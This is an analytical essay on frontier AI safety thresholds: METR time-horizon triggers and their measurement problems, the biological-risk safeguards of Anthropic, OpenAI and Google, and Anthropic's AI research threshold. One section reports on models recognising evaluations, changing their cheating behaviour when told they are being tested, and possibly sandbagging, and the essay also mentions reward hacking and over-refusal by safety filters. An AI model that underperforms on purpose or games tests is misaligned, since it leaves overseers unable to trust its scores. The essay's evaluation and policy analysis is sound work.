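Magic, a start-up that builds coding models and one of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, published a policy with a benchmark trigger in 2024. Under METR's template, a company using this kind of trigger can list public benchmarks and set a threshold score for each. A model that reaches any one of those scores sets off the trigger.

One suggested benchmark is ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. The template gives reference scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o, and leaves the company to set its own threshold. OpenAI released those two models four months apart in 2024. A threshold of 65% would have fallen between their scores, but it would have been useful for less than half a year before new models routinely passed it.

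When a model reaches one of the scores, a named person or team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the staff, and stricter rules take effect at once. The company also begins a fuller evaluation, which determines whether it halts further frontier development. It halts if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate for the model's abilities.

METR describes simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", so the template has the company publish two scores for each hazard: one below which it is confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and one it would expect from a model that has it. A score between the two doesn't establish whether the model has the capability, but a rule with a single threshold has to assign that whole range to one side or the other.

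### The case for a two-month line

The LessWrong proposal is a response to the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes progress from one generation of models to the next five times as fast for several months.

The post's first objection is that both tests fire too late. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speed-up would bring 30 months of progress before the test fired, which the post rounds up to three years. By the time a model outperformed the best human researchers, there would also be little time left to prepare.

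The second objection is that OpenAI does not explain how it would measure either condition. It gives no benchmark for a superhuman researcher, no way to tell whether two releases represent equal progress, and no exact number of months. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement.

The post also objects to an exit clause that lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and conclude, by its own assessment, that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

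The post instead proposes a halt at a two-month time horizon, roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The author concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and cares more that OpenAI commits to a concrete one. A concrete number would address the complaint about measurement and, if set low enough, the complaint about lateness. It would not address the exit clause, which concerns the response, so OpenAI could adopt the two-month threshold and still keep the clause.

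### When the line would be reached

To estimate a time horizon, METR first finds out how long skilled people take over each task in its suite. It then runs the model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the curve is logistic, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. The model itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

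METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, counts 167 working hours in a month, so two months is 334 hours. That is 12.4 times the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report for the best public models, or about 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching 334 hours takes 13 months, which puts the halt in December 2027. The LessWrong post assumed a doubling time of about 3.5 months and hoped for roughly two years to prepare.

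The date depends on several choices that aren't stated in the phrase "two months", including the growth rate and how the rule treats uncertainty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another analysis of the same data, puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but finds that other growth curves fit too. For uncertainty, the table assumes that later intervals will be proportionally as wide as the one Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

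| Assumption | Months from November 2026 to the halt |
|---|---|
| Horizon of 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 13.1 |
| True horizon is twice the measured one | 9.5 |
| True horizon is half the measured one | 16.7 |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 15.6 |
| Halt when the top of the 95% interval reaches 334 hours | 4.2 |
| Halt when the bottom of the 95% interval reaches 334 hours | 17.3 |
| Two calendar months (1,460 hours) instead of working months | 20.7 |

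A factor-of-two error in measurement moves the halt date by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. How the company treats the confidence interval matters far more. If it must halt as soon as METR cannot rule out a two-month horizon, it halts in spring 2027. If it may continue until METR is confident that the horizon has passed two months, it halts in spring 2028. A company could describe either policy as halting at a two-month horizon.

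The result also depends on the task suite. METR published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. Doubling every 3.6 months, that horizon would have grown to about 68 hours by November, but the best public models are at 27 hours. Opus 4.6 may have been ahead of the trend, the February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for models than their length implies. A single reading can also easily mislead. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, and in March, after the Opus 4.6 result, thought that forecast much too conservative, but it now looks close. A company bound by the rule could gain or lose months when METR changed its tasks, so the rule would have to name the suite version or say how to convert between versions.

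Timing is also a problem. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it does not measure every important one. In May 2026 it had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Its policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public. That works for tracking progress, but a trigger meant to hold back a release needs the result before the release, and one meant to stop development needs results for models that the company may never sell.

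### Too few long tasks

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) said the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, which reduced the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks.

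Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds tasks that should take people far longer. But to estimate a 334-hour horizon well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than 334 hours. Timing three people on each of 20 two-month tasks would take ten person-years of skilled work, and models might pass the threshold before they finished. The practical alternative is to have experts estimate how long the tasks would take, so the number depends partly on judgement.

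Even with existing timings, the horizon depends on the method of analysis. METR averages only the times of people who succeed. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then count as longer. That would bring the halt forward by between one and two months. But METR found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would delay the halt by about two months.

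*How to game the METR plot* shows one way the curve can go wrong. In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. There were only 14 samples between one and four hours.

Small samples can cause misses and false alarms. Suppose a model's true success rate on two-month tasks is 50% and the tester has 20 such tasks. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20, or 11 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 72%. If those tasks alone determined the horizon, and the curve had a steepness of 1, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2.6 in either direction, or almost five months of progress.

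Adding new tasks narrows the uncertainty in a score more than rerunning the same ones. METR found that, on tasks near its time horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has an even chance on each mixed task, six runs on each of 20 tasks give an interval of about 19 points either way, while one run on each of 120 tasks gives about 9 points. However, long tasks are the most expensive to make.

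A model that completes two-month tasks only half the time shows weak competence when nobody can check its results, and METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. But requiring greater reliability would worsen the shortage of tasks, because measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

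### Weak elicitation, leaked answers and cheating

Weak elicitation produces misses. Before a full run, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards, it also checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, the limit on how much text it may process. Suppose better tools would have raised a model's success rate on two-month tasks from 40% to 50%. With a steepness of 1, its measured horizon would have been 1.5 times as long, a difference of about two months of progress.

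METR's template sets a more demanding standard for ruling out dangerous abilities. The developer has to show that the model can't do a task even after the kind of effort a malicious person with the weights might make. That effort can include fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks), better prompts, more tools and several copies of the model working together. An independent body would need the developer's help with much of this. If a high score meant a compulsory halt, the developer would have little reason to offer its best tools.

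Leaked test items cause false alarms instead. About 15% of METR's suite was public in March 2026. Suppose a model could solve 40% of the tasks without having seen them, but had memorised every public one. If the public tasks were spread evenly through the suite, it would score 49%. This error is about as large as the one from weak elicitation in the previous example. METR keeps the other tasks private and requires that providers running open models on its behalf retain no data. A developer can also replace a compromised test, as OpenAI did with a contaminated cybersecurity benchmark.

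A model may also inflate its score through reward hacking, which means satisfying the program that grades the task without doing the work. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people then review those runs and correct the scores. This makes the result more accurate but less mechanical, because people have to decide what counts as cheating.

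### Tests that every new model passes

As models improve, tests saturate. Every new model scores near the top, so the score no longer separates a model just above the cutoff from one far above it. If a passing score triggers the alarm, every later release will trigger it, including any still below the real capability threshold. If the company then ignores the test, it will miss the model that does cross the threshold. Anthropic's quick biology tests are already saturated.

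Mechanical detectors are especially prone to saturation. They need tasks that a computer can score, but developers can use any such task to train models with reinforcement learning. According to METR's January note, models are trained extensively this way. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a test would therefore have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, and such tests are hard to build.

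METR has responded partly by adding work that requires judgement. In one exercise, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still have much room to improve on these tests, which resemble research more closely than a coding exercise does. But the results depend on what METR's employees consider useful, so a halt based on them would depend on human judgement at the detection stage too.

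### Models that recognise tests

These errors would occur even if models treated tests like any other work. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that recent models often suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

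An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, for instance whether it breaks a rule when it has the chance, while a capability test examines what it is able to do. AISI's figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 recognised capability tests as often, or that it performed worse on them. A model that recognises a capability test may still do its best, and the result is a miss only if the model also holds back.

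The evidence that recognition can change behaviour is better, though it also comes mostly from alignment tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, investigators found internal signs that the model regarded the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimates how much the choices changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, nobody can correct a test score for the effect.

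peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a more direct experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The test gave the model an opportunity to cheat. In one version the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the change of wording that had been most telling in earlier work. On a capability test, fewer shortcuts would even make the score more accurate. The worrying part is that one sentence about testing altered the model's conduct so much, because a model that adjusts its honesty to a test might also adjust its effort.

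Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, produces misses that may be hard to detect because the low scores look like ordinary inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists for this assessment include the possibility that those capabilities are stronger, and test recognition more common, than the company believes.

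Developers have several partial remedies, including making tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test to the model. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. Ordinary use also provides evidence of capability. If a model regularly completes difficult work for the company's staff, a low score on similar test tasks needs an explanation. Fine-tuning on the task, which METR's template already recommends for elicitation, should also make it harder for a model to hold back.

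None of these yields a single number that an outsider can check. AISI also warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. An independent body that applied the two-month rule would therefore need some evidence that the model had tried, as well as the time horizon, and would have to decide whether that evidence was good enough.

### Easier to check, further from the harm

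Passing a test on the two-month scale might still be weak evidence of a capacity for self-improvement. The tasks behind METR's number are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, while work that takes months usually involves other people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much worse when people assess the whole result than when an automatic check does. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software.

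*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If the OpenAI ratio also held at 50%, a two-month horizon on the benchmark would correspond to about ten hours of real work at OpenAI. The proposed halt would then probably be a false alarm if the danger is that AI can do research by itself. Supporters of an early halt may accept that, but they should then defend stopping development when AI can do ten hours of real research work, rather than when it can produce a conference paper.

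Measuring the acceleration of research directly would track the danger more closely. METR attempted this at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This partly answers the LessWrong post's complaint that nobody can measure OpenAI's fivefold criterion. The estimate is imprecise, but its whole interval lies below five, so a company with Anthropic's results could say with some confidence that it had not met that criterion. A threshold of two would be much harder to apply because it lies in the middle of the interval.

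However, outsiders can't repeat the measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Even people who saw that material could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way. A regulator enforcing such a threshold would have to trust METR or obtain the same access.

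The time horizon is much easier to check, especially compared with a finding that rests on overall judgement. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered it. With a fixed numerical threshold, the answer is set before the test. Outsiders can also forecast when the threshold will be crossed and see when a company changes it. Those benefits remain even if crossing it only starts a fuller investigation, as in METR's template, and errors in the number then do much less damage than if it triggered a halt.

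## Biological weapons thresholds: acting on "cannot rule out"

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that might have been able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. None of the companies had established that its model could do so, but all three treated the possibility as reason enough to add safeguards before release.

The thresholds the developers applied contained no numbers. Anthropic's threshold covered models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's "High" level covered models that could "meaningfully help" a novice to create severe biological harm. Google's required a "substantial increase" in a poorly resourced person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. People had to decide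 what "significantly", "meaningfully" and "substantial" meant.

### Google's alert and response plan

Google's procedure comes closest to a two-step trigger. Its capability thresholds go by the name of critical capability levels. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest, the company takes these steps:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations" on it, using tools and computing power like those that later users will probably have. They test later versions again if the model has become materially more capable.
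2. They compare the evidence with an alert threshold, which is meant to fire if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
3. After an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and how much risk it poses, with inside and outside experts as needed.
4. It draws up a response plan, usually consisting of better security for the weights and safeguards on use. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include a new alert threshold.
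5. It tests the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. For a model at the critical level, it also writes a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.
6. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only then may outside users have the model.

The alarm in step 2 does not have to be mechanical. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) generally tied alert thresholds to evaluations. Since April 2026, the thresholds may also draw on expert assessments and other information.

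Version 3.0 also lacked step 4's option of setting a new alert threshold. Its equivalent passage offered extra capability assessments for a model still far from the critical level. Resetting the alert threshold makes sense when a test has saturated, but it also lets a company change the threshold just after a model has reached it. Google aims to inform governments when a model at the critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so an alert that led only to a new alert threshold could stay private.

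Step 5 also has a weakness. When Google estimates the remaining risk, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. When several companies approach a threshold within a few months of each other, as they did in 2025, the least careful company can therefore lower the standard for the rest.

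Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model released in August 2025 under an earlier version of the framework, triggered the biology alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already triggered a cybersecurity alert, but it mentions no earlier biology alert, so Deep Think was probably the first Gemini model to trigger that one.

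Deep Think scored higher than its predecessors on all the multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmarks that Google reported. Its long answers were often more detailed, but did not consistently get a user past every difficult step. Google also asked eight of its own experts and seven outsiders to work through attack scenarios with the model and estimate how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it was substantially more helpful than web searches for some parts of the process. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of this assessment and the model's general ability. Whether it had reached the critical level itself needed "further study".

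Google's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed a safety case before the launch and made the release decision. The company added filters against dangerous answers, monitoring of use with human review, and bans for abusive accounts. Its security already met the level the framework then required, so the alert did not require any more. Google gives no figure for the cost of the safeguards. In automated tests, Deep Think did 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe, and it sometimes refused harmless requests. Those tests covered all subjects, so they don't show how many biologists the new filters turned away.

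### Anthropic decides before the test

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the biology threshold to be released with ordinary protections, but it had improved on some of the relevant tests. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explains that it then decided to protect its next, most advanced model more strongly, whether or not tests would later show a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice with them. Anthropic writes "we decided" without naming a person or a committee.

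The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the substitute tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections it had never used before. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the worry was that the model could help a novice terrorist.

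One of the tests did have a numerical limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, lists scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The Opus 4 group's score was 2.53 times the control group's, below the limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk.

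A mechanical rule would therefore not have triggered a response. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit and acted as though the rule had triggered one. This was the useful kind of discretion in the worked example from the earlier chapter on misses and false alarms, where people may add a response when the rule does not trigger one.

It was also a reasonable reading of a very small trial. If the 13 points are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are 95% confidence intervals, it runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. The limit of 2.8 is well inside both ranges, so the trial could not establish whether Opus 4 was above or below it.

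"Cannot rule out" did not trigger stricter safeguards for every model, however. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 under the ordinary standard because its improvements did not approach the threshold. Sonnet 4's ratio in the planning trial was 1.70.

Under ASL-3, separate models called classifiers scan users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. It added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, such as requiring a second person to approve access and limiting how fast data can leave its secure systems. By then 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just inside the 5% to 10% range expected under the standard.

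Anthropic describes the extra computing the classifiers need as moderate, and it expected them to block legitimate questions only in a narrow range of traffic. It published no rate for ordinary customers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a classifier whose false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5% when researchers quickly retrained it to resist new attacks. Biologists might therefore be blocked more often than most customers, who don't ask such questions. Anthropic thought it could reduce the problem by training on more harmless biology, and it offers exemptions to organisations it has vetted.

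### OpenAI adds up small steps

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first product the company had classed as "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of "High".

Several of OpenAI's tests came with human scores for comparison, so we can apply the hypothetical fixed rules below to OpenAI's results and see what each rule would have done.

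| Rule: the alarm fires if the model beats | ChatGPT Agent | Earlier models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The average human score on virology troubleshooting (40%) | Fires | Fires for all of them, even GPT-4o |
| The 80th-percentile expert on hands-on laboratory knowledge (63%) | Fires | Fires for all of them |
| The experts' consensus score on the same test (80%) | Silent | Silent for all of them |
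| The median expert on correcting laboratory protocols (42%) | Silent | Silent for all of them |

None of these rules would have separated ChatGPT Agent from its predecessors, because the first two would have triggered long before it and the other two would not have triggered at all.

The clearest sign of something new came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model for OpenAI. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, whereas OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the difference, and ten questions is a small sample.

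OpenAI also had seven experts use a version of the model without safeguards for three to five hours each. They saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Novices would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could delay even semi-experienced people by months. The evidence was worrying, but it was weakest for novices, the group the threshold was about.

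OpenAI acted because its earlier models had already been close to the "High" level and each new one was a little better. A company that compares each release only with the one before may never see a change large enough to count, even if the total change is large. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommended treating the model as "High" and later found the safeguards sufficient. The company gave GPT-5, released three weeks later, the same precautionary treatment.

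The safeguards drew on more than a year of work. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether each answer is safe to show. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates tried to get past an early version of these defences. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven general attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched them before release.

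The safeguards blocked some answers to legitimate users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material, but 35% of what it flagged was harmless. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent was needlessly cautious. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted more wrongly blocked answers to catch more dangerous ones.

In ordinary use, a much larger share of the blocked conversations may be harmless, because hardly anyone is planning an attack. Suppose one biology conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the system blocks 84% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 12 harmless conversations for every dangerous one it blocked. OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted users in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences, whom the blocking would otherwise affect most.

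### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that the uncertainty around Opus 4 was a lasting problem. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models did too well on quick biology tests for it to argue that the risk was low, but their scores were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

Comparing novices who work in a laboratory with and without a model's help would come closer to the real task. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but reports that the results remain ambiguous and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

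Such a trial may not give a clear answer, partly because it may have too few participants. Suppose 5% of unaided novices would complete a demanding series of laboratory tasks, and a model doubled that to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 75 in each group, they would miss it about four times in five. Measuring progress on single steps would require fewer people, but success on those steps is weaker evidence that someone could complete the whole series.

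A delayed trial result is more useful if it shows that the model gave novices a great deal of help, because newer and stronger models presumably do as well. A finding of no benefit applies only to the old model. A laboratory trial can therefore confirm a concern long after it was raised, but it can rarely rule out the risk for a model that a company is about to release.

Faster human trials have the opposite weakness. OpenAI gave people with scientific training outside biology two one-hour written quizzes, one with ChatGPT Agent and one without. The average score on one topic was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it; on the other, it was 36.9% with and 37.8% without. But participants used the product with its safeguards on, so the result is some evidence that the safeguards worked and little evidence of what the model could have done without them. OpenAI had also designed the study to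 detect only a large effect.

### Were the alarms true?

Google's alert is the easiest to defend because it was meant to trigger before a model reached the critical level. It would have been a mistake only if Deep Think had been far from that level, and estimates from 15 experts are evidence, though not proof, that it was not far.

Anthropic and OpenAI had no separate early alarm in these cases. They applied the safeguards meant for models that cross the capability threshold, while stating that they had not established that their models had crossed it. Whether the models had done so remains undecided. In February 2026, Anthropic still reported "substantial uncertainty" about whether its models had definitively passed the thresholds they had approached.

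In principle, a large enough trial of Opus 4 without safeguards could come close to settling the question, once somebody had set a numerical threshold for "significantly assist". But the companies had no way to settle it before release. The absence of an attack since then doesn't settle it either, because few people attempt such attacks, and those who might have used these models faced the safeguards.

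The three cases are also not independent warnings. SecureBio advised Anthropic on how an attack might happen, tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, and created one of the benchmarks that Google used. If its tests overstate what a model can do for a novice, all three companies will have made the same error.

### Why precaution was easy

The companies could act without resolving the uncertainty because safeguards cost much less than a pause. In the earlier worked example, a pause was worthwhile if the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was above 5%. If safeguards cost a tenth as much as a pause and prevent 80% of the harm, they are worthwhile above about 0.6%. Nobody who had seen the results for Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent could plausibly have put the chance that low.

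A long halt that cost ten times as much as the pause in the example and prevented all the harm would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 50%, and the evidence in 2025 did not clearly support a figure that high. The same test results can therefore justify classifiers but not a halt. Anthropic writes that it implemented ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs", but may not be able to do the same for higher levels. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". This argument was part of Anthropic's case for rewriting its policy in 2026.

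The record in biology is encouraging only in showing that companies will act on an uncertain alarm when they can still release the product. None of the three had to give up a launch, and Anthropic and Google had much of the response ready when the alarm came.

A cheap response also weakens the incentive to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model was below the threshold. But in the example, proving that would save the company at most a tenth of the cost of a pause, while a convincing trial would be slow and expensive. Nine months later, the protections were still in place and it was unresolved whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

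### What outsiders can learn from a precautionary alarm

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act as well. It now admits that this mostly failed, because its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

The objection to precautionary activation is that it makes this failure likely. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold will raise many false alarms, and outsiders will learn to discount them. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed, an alarm from the ordinary detector in the earlier example raises that to 47%. An alarm from a precautionary detector that catches 99% of crossings, but also fires on 63% of models that have not crossed, raises it only to 15%. The precautionary alarm would give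 a legislator who was unsure whether to impose costs on a whole industry little reason to change position.

The companies' published evidence did not make up for this. After the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI asked exactly how Anthropic had reached its conclusion, and whether the industry's biology tests measure the risk at all. The published evidence shows that the scores rose, but not what score would have changed Anthropic's decision.

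One reply is that an alarm is meant first to prevent harm, and that persuading outsiders is not worth releasing unprotected models. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classing ChatGPT Agent as "High" without definitive evidence and calls that kind of precaution essential. If companies waited for evidence that would convince a sceptical legislator, they would release one unprotected model after another while the laboratory trials ran.

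A precautionary detector is also more informative than an ordinary one when it does not fire. The same observer's estimate falls from 10% to 0.3%, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary detector. Anthropic therefore made a stronger statement about Sonnet 4 by leaving it under the ordinary standard than it made about Opus 4 by activating ASL-3.

The reply succeeds as a defence of the safeguards, but it does not give outsiders the evidence they need to support anything more burdensome. To provide that evidence, a company has to distinguish between being unable to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold and having good evidence that it has. All three companies did so in their 2025 documents, which stated plainly that the question was open. None of them had fixed in advance what result would move a model from one finding to the other. If Anthropic had announced before its planning trial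 that a ratio of at least 2.8 would mean "crossed" and a lower ratio above 2 would mean "cannot rule out", Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 would have triggered the same safeguards, and outsiders would have known how to interpret it.

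## Anthropic's AI research threshold and the end of its pause commitment

Anthropic could respond to a warning about biological risk by adding classifiers and still launch the product, but its thresholds for AI research could have forced it to stop. An AI that does AI research can help build its successor, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, capabilities may grow faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. Anthropic had promised to hold back in that situation regardless of what its competitors did, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

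### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, when it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights to the ASL-3 standard and write an "affirmative case". The case had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. It required at least enough security to stop state-backed attackers from stealing the weights.

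Version 2.2 applied the "cannot rule out" standard, which put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic had neither those nor an equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw the model from users or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

By late 2025, crossing AI R&D-4 would by itself have required little more of Anthropic. The company already had ASL-3 security, and it had written a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 that it thought would serve as the affirmative case for that model. But once a model crossed AI R&D-4, the policy would also have required Anthropic to show separately that the model was well below AI R&D-5. Anthropic later wrote that the safeguards for its higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

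### Asking the staff

Anthropic first tried to rule out AI R&D-4 with fixed scores. It took a score below them to mean that a model clearly could not do a junior researcher's job, and it looked more closely at models that scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model scored 0.604 on a suite of research tasks, just over the limit of 0.6. In another test it made a piece of low-level code 252 times faster, against a limit of 100. It stayed below a few limits, such as the 90% limit for the harder tests of a compiler it had written, where it passed 69%.

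The closer scrutiny was mainly a survey of 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Anthropic's coding agent, who each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic would count the survey towards ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher, and if their median estimate of its boost to productivity was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate was a doubling of productivity.

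This rule was lenient for a company that was supposed to show its model was well below the threshold. Even if eight of the 18 had said the model had crossed it, the result would still have met that part of the rule.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The fixed scores were therefore of little use, and the finding rested mainly on a new survey of 16 staff. This time Anthropic included people who were not heavy users, and it set no rule in advance for interpreting the answers. Anthropic asked whether three months of improvements to tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven participants said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

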